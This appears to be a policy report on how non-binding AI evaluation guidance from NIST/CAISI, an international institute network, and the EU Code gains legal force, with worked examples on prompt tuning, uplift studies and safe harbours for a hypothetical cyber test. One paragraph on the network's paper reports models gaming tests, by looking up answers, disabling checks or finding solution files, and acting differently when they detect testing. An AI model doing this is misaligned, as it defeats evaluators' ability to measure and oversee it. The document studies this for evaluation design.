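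The groups asked NIST to "require" documentation of whether a benchmark can detect discrimination, and to make some assessments mandatory. NIST can't do either in a voluntary paper. The groups wrote to NIST anyway because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and they thought NIST had the expertise and credibility to set expectations. They also said that developers often optimise their models for whatever evaluators measure. If they are right, an omission from even a voluntary paper can affect how companies build their models.

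### The international network's paper

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use tests that others have built. The network completed it around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

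Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much chemistry a model has learned. Following the paper, the evaluator first records the reason for the test, perhaps to compare two models or to assess the risk of misuse. The evaluator then defines the ability precisely, such as answering graduate-level chemistry questions, and states what the test leaves out, such as laboratory skill. To complete this step, the evaluator explains why the chosen questions are a good measure of that ability.

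The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of the questions. A good benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and its answers have not leaked into their training data. It also helps to know how well people do on it, because a score of 10 percent might be poor or impressive depending on how many questions a trained chemist can answer.

For the protocol, the network says evaluators should always score the models' answers in the same way. They don't always have to use the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. When software or another AI model does the scoring, the evaluator should check a sample of its decisions against human judgement.

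The main advice on elicitation is to keep the questions used for tuning prompts separate from those used for the final score. With 404 chemistry questions, an evaluator might explore with four, tune on 300 and keep the last 100 for the result. This prevents the evaluator from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions, but it leaves fewer questions to score. If the model gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and about 5 with 400. The network calls the percentages in this split a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning questions matters more than their share, so an evaluator with a large benchmark can keep a larger share for the final score.

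The evaluator should also record how much reasoning the model was allowed to do, which company's servers ran it, whether its safeguards were on, and which settings the evaluator tried and rejected. The same model can produce noticeably different results on different providers' servers. A regulator with these records could tell whether a low score was due to the model's limits or to too little effort in testing it.

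The network recommends starting with small runs, because errors in a test are easier and cheaper to fix before the main run. Evaluators should read transcripts to find out why a model failed. It may have misread an instruction, given a correct answer in the wrong format or refused without saying so. Models can also succeed by cheating, for instance by searching for the answers online, disabling a check that they would fail or finding a solution file left on the test computer. Some behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The network acknowledges that evaluators don't yet have a reliable way to measure this when the model does not mention it.

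A faulty setup can make a model look weaker than it is, so the network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is useful for ordinary benchmarks, but less so for tests of dangerous capabilities if the developer's own testing was weak, because two flawed tests would give similar results.

The paper leaves out most of what the invented cyber test involves. It gives no detailed advice on agents, which use tools over many steps, and refers readers to NIST and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. It also excludes tests of safeguards, assessments that need specialist judges, studies of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much it helps people, and "open-world" evaluations, a newer field. It doesn't explain how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. A regulator could borrow its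 advice on prompts and records, but the paper doesn't supply a set of company networks or a pass mark.

The network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and it plans to focus on agents next. Until then, the most detailed advice it has agreed on covers tests that are easier to run than those used to find the most serious cyber risks.

The network does not say which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. The French institute, INESIA, suggests in a separate post that evaluators identify the decision the test will inform, start with light tests and go further only if those find something. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards. Such withholding would limit what a regulator could put in public guidance, since a complete specification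 for a biological weapons test might help people trying to make such weapons.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published SP 2400-801, a draft about "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what its users can do. Uplift was one of the subjects the network had excluded. NIST is taking comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2. A final version is therefore unlikely before the spring.

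In a typical uplift study, researchers have some people do a task with the AI system and others do it without, then compare how well the two groups do. Such a study can show things that a benchmark misses. For example, a model may help a beginner past the hardest step of an attack that it fails to complete alone, or it may score high but be little help to someone who does not know what to ask.

Uplift studies need many people. If 12 of 30 participants succeed with the model and 6 of 30 succeed without it, the difference is 20 percentage points. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the model may have made no difference. With 80 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 34. Recruiting and training 160 people can take months, and by then the developer may have released a better model.

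The choice of comparison can decide the result of an uplift test. The International Network describes uplift as an improvement over a "status quo" such as internet search, but the status quo changes as people get used to AI. Suppose 20 percent of beginners succeed with search alone, and 30, 40 and 50 percent succeed with three successive models. Each model adds ten points to what people could already do, but the third adds thirty points compared with search. A regulator that required extra safeguards for any model with at least 15 points of uplift would require them from the second model onward if it compared each model with search, but would never require them if it compared each model with the one before.

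This choice is partly about acceptable risk, like the limits in the FDA's diabetes guidance. An institute can explain how to measure uplift against either comparison, but it has no mandate to decide how much extra help to criminals society should accept.

### How the papers gain legal force

An institute's paper has legal effect only when a legislature, a buyer or a company decides to refer to it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to keep their own commitments. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

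A developer might promise in its framework to keep its tuning tasks separate from its scored ones, as the network advises. If its staff then tune the prompts on the scored tasks, the developer has broken a published commitment, and California can penalise it. A competitor that never made the promise could do the same without breaking its framework. The law therefore makes institute papers more useful as evidence, but it also gives lawyers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a sentence such as "we consider recognised practices where appropriate" would be hard to violate.

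The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, part of its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. This defence is narrower than a general safe harbour, because following a framework is not enough if the company did not find the violation itself. The profile gives broad advice on managing risk, including testing, so a company could comply with it and still choose most of the settings of a cyber test.

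Government buyers can go further than either law by putting a whole test specification in a contract. NIST has announced an agreement between the US institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the agreement, the institute supports evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. A supplier that wanted the business would have a strong reason to follow the institute's methods. But a company that fails the test can still sell the model to other customers.

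Testing agreements, by contrast, let the institute apply its methods itself. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on national security testing in May 2026, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). The institute can choose the tasks and prompts instead of relying on the developer's effort, which addresses a serious weakness of voluntary advice. However, the institute still depends on the developer's cooperation and has no regulatory power to stop a release if the results are alarming.

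| Route | What makes the institute's text matter | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer has to keep its published promises | Promise little |
| Texas's defence | Following a recognised framework can help the developer avoid liability | Choose another recognised framework |
| Federal purchasing | The developer wants the sale | Sell to other customers |
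| Testing agreement | The institute runs its own tests | Decline to sign |

In the EU, institute papers could help define the state of the art that Article 55 requires. The network's paper notes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but a company still needs a method for meeting those requirements. A company that followed the network's steps could cite an approach developed by ten institutes, including the EU's representative. This would probably count for more than a report of one AI Office workshop, though neither would bind a court.

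Insurers and certifiers may also use the papers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) warned that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance and certification, and asked NIST to address those uses. If an insurer charged more to cover a model without a recognised evaluation, its developer would be under pressure to get one without any change in the law.

Congress could tie advice more closely to enforcement. By early December 2026, members had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST, arrange for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, giving developers much the same reason to follow the recommended tests as drug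 companies have. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which would leave more of the detail to other documents.

### When the publisher changes

A legislature that relies on an institute's papers also relies on the government that runs the institute. The US institute has had three names in less than two years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety". The second change followed President Trump's campaign to call AI "SI" ("Super Intelligence"). Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the Homeland Security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights that November.

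The new name doesn't necessarily change the institute's tests, but its stated tasks now include more than measurement. CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work with NIST staff to ensure US dominance of international standards. In February 2026, NIST said the institute would keep advocating for US interests in the international network. A foreign regulator might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would recommend a test that American companies found inconvenient.

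The Wall Street Journal has reported that the White House reined in CAISI. Restrictions could affect whether CAISI can test models, publish results or write methods, and each would have different consequences for a regulator. CAISI has continued to write methods, as it published its uplift draft in late November. The draft is weaker evidence that CAISI is free to test models or publish awkward findings, because a general paper on method does not embarrass any particular company.

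NIST as a whole has also kept publishing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a report on analysing benchmark results, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote one on monitoring AI systems after release. NIST invited comments on a broader evaluation framework in August and released a draft on attacks against AI systems in November. The earliest document in the table below comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page, which NIST updated in January 2025.

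| Date | Document | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft |
| January 2026 | AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft |
| February 2026 | AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Report |
| March 2026 | AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Report |
| August 2026 | AI 200-2 | General evaluation framework | Draft |
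| November 2026 | SP 2400-102e2026 | Attacks on AI systems and defences | Draft |
| November 2026 | SP 2400-801 | How much AI helps its users | Draft |

The technical advice has survived both name changes, and much of it, such as the warning against tuning a prompt on the scored questions, has no obvious political slant. A government has more influence over which subjects its institute covers. CAISI's page says its evaluations of national security risks will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its tasks do not include discrimination, the main concern of the groups that signed NFHA's letter. A state that wanted developers to test for discrimination would have to find a test from another publisher or write one itself.

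International cooperation would only partly make up for the loss of NIST's draft AI 800-2. The network's paper refers readers to the draft for more detail at least seven times, on subjects from choosing benchmarks to writing the test software. If NIST withdrew it, evaluators could keep using copies, and the other institutes could write their own version. But nobody would have to update the old one, and the parts about particular tasks and settings would go out of date first.

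A legislature can protect itself against unwelcome changes by naming a fixed edition of the guidance, but then it has to amend the law whenever the guidance improves. Texas instead chose the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so federal officials can change the terms of a defence under Texas law without a vote in Texas. This is a practical concern, because the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the underlying framework in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Texas also accepts other recognised frameworks, so a company that disliked a revision could follow a different one. California refers broadly to standards and best practices, which makes its law even less dependent on a single publisher but gives developers less idea of which test to run.

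## What firms cannot tell from guidance, and what would help

California's law leaves developers to decide which standards and best practices matter. That is one of five questions a developer may be unable to answer from non-binding documents:

1. Which documents count?
2. What do they require?
3. Will the regulator accept a different method?
4. How long will the text stay the same?
5. Does following the text protect the firm?

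A regulator can answer some of these questions and leave the rest open. Generic drug companies know exactly which limits the FDA recommends, but the agency has also told them not to rely on its guidance.

### The five questions in one cyber test

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU's Code is preparing the invented cyber test for a new model. It decided who would control the testing budget in 2025, before the European Commission published its checklist for assigning responsibilities. The Commission says assigning responsibilities was the part of Commitment 8 that most needed clarifying. If the developer's arrangements differ from the checklist, it has to guess whether officials will expect it to reorganise.

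The developer also has to work out how much effort the Code requires to match a likely attacker. After two weeks of work on prompts, the model breaks into one network in 6 percent of attempts. After four weeks the figure is 9 percent and still rising, and the developer has set its own pass mark at 10 percent. The Code doesn't specify when the developer may stop working on prompts. Martino Lena lists when to stop testing as one of the decisions that shape a model's safety but that providers don't have to disclose.

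The final version of the model will be ready only a week before release, so the developer would rather test a version from a month earlier. It believes the last month of training changes little. The Commission might accept that argument, but the developer may not find out until after the release.

Detailed guidance can also change before a developer has got enough use out of what it built to follow it. Suppose new guidance describes a type of company network that costs $2 million to build, and the developer releases a model every three months. If the description stays in place for two years, the developer can use the network for eight releases, at $250,000 each. If officials change it after six months, the developer can use the network for only two releases, at $1 million each. A developer that expects a change may put off building the network.

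Suppose a developer follows every recommendation in the guidance and finds no problems, and criminals later use the model to attack a hospital. The developer's commitments under the Code would count in its favour if the Commission set a fine, but they would be at best evidence of care if the hospital or anyone else sued.

### Why companies signed the EU Code or refused

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. The companies' public statements from that summer give some idea of what worried them, although companies also write such statements to influence the rules.

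OpenAI said it would sign because it saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Google also agreed to sign but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

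Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and thought the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created "legal uncertainties" for developers and included measures far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, 2025).

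Kaplan made two different complaints. Clearer wording from officials can help a company that can't tell what a measure requires, but a company that thinks a measure goes beyond the Act may understand it and still not want to follow it. xAI also objected to the content, and it accepted the chapter that covers testing. These statements are therefore weak evidence that unclear test requirements kept companies away from the Code.

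Most of the companies that hesitated have since joined. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also included Mistral, one of several European companies that had asked for a two-year delay to the Act. Meta was still not listed, and xAI still had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the Code, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

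In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land (2026) points out that a company can accept one code and reject the other without contradicting itself. The labelling code is specific in places, such as its requirement that signatories watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Meta may have found definite rules easier to accept, or may just have disliked these rules less. Meta still warned that more labels and disclosures could add "regulatory complexity".

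### Whether the Code binds companies in practice

A company that doesn't sign the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, without knowing in advance what officials will accept. On one view, this uncertainty leaves companies no real choice but to sign, so the Code binds them in practice whatever its legal status.

The European Commission promotes the Code by promising signatories more legal certainty and trust than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. Companies that don't sign might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. The Commission says in an FAQ on its enforcement powers that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

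But companies had other reasons to sign, such as OpenAI's plans to expand in Europe. And Meta refused to sign even though a fine of 3 percent of its annual revenue would be almost $7 billion, based on its revenue of $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its refusal shows that a company with enough money and lawyers can take the risk, although a smaller one might not.

There is also no public evidence yet that the Commission treats companies outside the Code more harshly. The best-known requests for information went to OpenAI and Anthropic after serious incidents, and both companies had signed the Code. It is early to judge, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August.

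The argument is more convincing for the Code's procedures than for its tests. Parrillo's research on guidance gives good reason to expect most companies to follow the Code because it is safer, so they will probably write risk frameworks and look for outside evaluators much as it describes. But a company that signs still chooses its own networks, number of attempts and pass mark. If the next edition named particular tests, a company that had not signed would have to defend every setting it changed, and would face much more pressure to conform.

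### Guidelines that arrive late

Guidance can't reduce uncertainty until officials publish it. The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. It postponed them, missing a deadline for the second time, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. A week before the February deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had said the guidelines needed to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

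Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released a draft and opened a public consultation on 19 May. That was 106 days after the deadline and 75 days before the duties were originally due to start, on 2 August. Earlier in May, EU negotiators had agreed to postpone the duties, which now start in December 2027 for job-applicant software.

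Until May, the maker of such software therefore had to prepare for an August deadline without even an official draft on whether the duties applied to it. Hiring staff and writing the documents risked spending the money more than a year too early, while waiting would have left it less than three months to comply if the negotiations failed. The Commission does not appear to have published final guidelines by early December, so companies still have only a draft.

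Companies learned some of the Commission's plans from the press. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), journalists reported in February 2026 on a Commission document showing which secondary measures under the Act the Commission intended to advance that year and which it would probably defer. In July, the Commission published its guidelines on labelling AI-generated content thirteen days before the labelling duties took effect.

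These delays are only indirect evidence about AI testing, because sorting thousands of products into legal categories is harder than describing a test for a small number of advanced models. But officials may also be slow to publish guidance on a test if they try to answer every question first. A regulator could instead publish the parts it is sure of and give a date for the rest.

### What each remedy answers

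There are several ways to make guidance more predictable, and each answers only some of the five questions.

| Remedy | What it tells a firm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Whether following the text protects it | May protect a test that misses the danger |
| Presumption of conformity | Which document counts, and partly whether following it protects the firm | Standards take years to write |
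| Duty to comply or explain | Which document counts and how to depart from it | Companies may give empty explanations |
| Advance meeting | What the text requires and whether its own method is likely to do | Staff time, and other firms learn nothing |
| Published reasons | Which other methods the regulator has accepted or refused | Staff time and the risk of exposing trade secrets |
| Version dates and transition periods | How long it can use the current text | Old tests remain acceptable for longer |

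A presumption of conformity protects a company more than the EU's Code does, but the company needs a harmonised standard to follow. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. That wait of more than three years was about twice as long as SWE-bench Verified remained a useful test. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

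The standard published in October covers how organisations manage quality, which changes more slowly than test tasks. Standards bodies could reasonably take the same approach to AI testing by specifying how to keep records, separate tuning tasks from scored ones and calculate margins of error. The company would get a presumption for those parts of its test but would still have to defend its choice of networks.

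Under a **comply-or-explain duty**, a company must either follow a named document or explain why it did not. British listed companies have long done this with a code on how to run their boards. The developer that tested a month-old version of its model would have to say so, and might report both versions' scores on a few tasks. If a company gave no explanation, the regulator could penalise it without first proving that its test was inadequate.

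A company can explain a poor test convincingly. The Future Society and other groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results.

In an **advance meeting**, a developer can ask about its own method before paying for the test, as drug companies can with the FDA. The EU's AI Office holds "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office describes these as its preferred first tool and says they may intensify now that it can also impose fines. If a dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns, the Office can use its formal powers. A developer may therefore hesitate to be frank, since asking whether three attempts are enough suggests that it made only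 three.

Meetings also take skilled staff. Suppose ten developers each release a model every two months, and each release needs one meeting that occupies three officials for two weeks. That adds up to 360 weeks of work a year, or about eight full-time officials. Eight is a manageable number, but the same specialists would also have to run the Commission's own evaluations and investigate incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

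By **publishing the reasons** for a decision, a regulator can let other companies learn what one company learned in a meeting. Parrillo calls this "principled flexibility", and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended a version of it to agencies in Recommendation 2017-5. An agency that accepts a method other firms could also use should tell those firms, the public, and the officials likely to hear the same argument, leaving out confidential information.

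ACUS recommends publishing reasons only for acceptances. For refusals, it suggests an appeal to a senior official who is not the direct superior of the staff who refused. An AI regulator would help developers by publishing its reasons for refusals too. Suppose it rejected a month-old version of a model because the last month of training had raised the model's success rate in cyber tests by 15 percentage points. The next developer would then know to measure that change before making a similar request.

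Some of the measures in Recommendation 2017-5 cost almost nothing, such as naming the officials who will consider other methods and telling staff not to suggest that guidance is binding. Training staff and giving requests to an office that is used to cooperating with outsiders cost more. ACUS would spend that money first on guidance with large effects, including guidance that makes the rules more lenient in practice. It gives lower priority to documents that are useful mainly because everyone does the same thing, and a standard format for reporting test scores would probably be one of them.

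Recommendation 2017-5 covers only policy statements, but ACUS (2019) largely extended the same practices to interpretive rules. An AI regulator would need both recommendations, because a document explaining what "evaluate" means would usually be an interpretive rule.

**Version dates and transition periods** show a developer how long it can use a test. A regulator might publish version 2 on 1 March and accept version 1 for any model whose final tests begin before 1 June. Developers would not have to repeat nearly finished tests, but some models would go through outdated ones. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks that models can complete become more than 1.5 times as long in three months and about 2.4 times as long in six. Transition periods should therefore be short for token limits and prompts, but can be longer for report formats.

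Drafts need dates as well. ACUS suggests that an agency could state in each draft when it will automatically adopt or withdraw the document. Otherwise, the agency should at least say which old drafts still reflect its thinking. ACUS also advises against requiring every agency to seek written comments on all its guidance, partly because an understaffed agency might then leave many documents in draft indefinitely.

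### When a safe harbour outlives its test

A safe harbour gives a developer the most certainty about whether it is protected, but it can protect a developer that knows its model is dangerous. Suppose a legislature decides that a developer meets its duty to evaluate if it runs the test the regulator names and follows the result, and that neither the regulator nor a victim can argue otherwise. On 1 January, the regulator names the hypothetical cyber test, with ten attempts on each of five networks and 10 million tokens per attempt. A model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds more than once on any one network.

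By December, models can make good use of far more tokens. At the official limit, a new model breaks into one of the networks in 5 percent of attempts and never into the others, so it avoids the extra safeguards about 91 percent of the time. With 100 million tokens, it breaks into the same network in 60 percent of attempts and would avoid the safeguards less than 0.2 percent of the time.

The developer's engineers have seen both results. The developer runs the official test, passes and releases the model without extra safeguards. Criminals then give the model 100 million tokens and use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

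Under a permanent safe harbour, the regulator can't penalise the developer and the hospital can't recover its losses. The developer also had little reason to pay for the better test, since the result could only add to its costs. ACUS warned that lenient guidance can similarly harm the people the law protects.

Old tests can also overstate what a model can do. If the test networks become too easy, every strong model breaks into them, and developers have to add safeguards even to models that could not attack a real company. A safe harbour is most dangerous when the test's token limits or prompts are out of date, because models then look weaker than they are.

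The legislature could make the protection expire, for example six months after the regulator publishes each version of the test. Or it could withdraw the protection from a developer that knows the test is inadequate. The table shows how each rule treats four developers that run the January test and pass.

| Developer | Permanent safe harbour | Expires after six months | Lost if the developer knows |
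|---|---|---|---|
| Releases in March, sees no problem with the test | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Releases in May, knows the test misses the danger | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Releases in December, sees no problem with the test | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Releases in December, knows the test misses the danger | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

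An expiry date is easy to apply because nobody has to prove what the developer knew. But it depends on the regulator publishing new versions on time. If the regulator took two years, as the FDA often has when finalising drafts, developers would have protection for the first six months and none for the next eighteen. The regulator might then be tempted to renew the old test without checking it. The legislature could prevent this by allowing renewal only after the regulator has tried the test on current models with a much higher token limit and published the results. Texas ties its defence to the latest version of NIST's profile, which doesn't help if that version is out of date.

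The European Commission announced in advance that its leniency towards companies that signed the Code would end on 2 August 2026, so companies knew how long it would last. But the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models during that period anyway, so the leniency gave them less protection than it might appear.

Withdrawing protection from a developer that knows the test is inadequate would cover the company in the example, however old the test was. But it would be hard to say what counts as knowing. One engineer may have written a worried message that no manager read, or the company may have seen the problem with one model and wrongly assumed that the next was different. A developer could also keep its protection by never trying a higher token limit. The legislature could close that gap by adding "or should have known", but courts would then have to decide what a careful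 developer would have discovered, which is close to the question they would face without a safe harbour.

A better rule would use both ideas but define knowledge narrowly. The safe harbour would expire on a fixed date, and a developer would lose it sooner if it released a model without reporting to the regulator a test result it had showing that the official test missed a serious danger. A worried message would not be enough to remove it, so developers could more easily predict when they were protected. The safe harbour could also cover only fines, leaving the regulator free to order a new test or extra safeguards for a model already on the market. Whether to let the hospital sue is a separate choice, and the case for it is strongest when the developer hid a result.

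Developers would still have a reason not to look for bad results, so the legislature could make a small check a condition of protection. Before each release, the developer would make two more attempts on each network, with 100 million tokens per attempt. These ten attempts would use up to a billion tokens on top of the official test's 500 million, tripling the total. If the model succeeds in 60 percent of such attempts on one network, the check would reveal the problem about 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²). A developer that skipped the check would lose its protection without anyone having to prove what its engineers knew.
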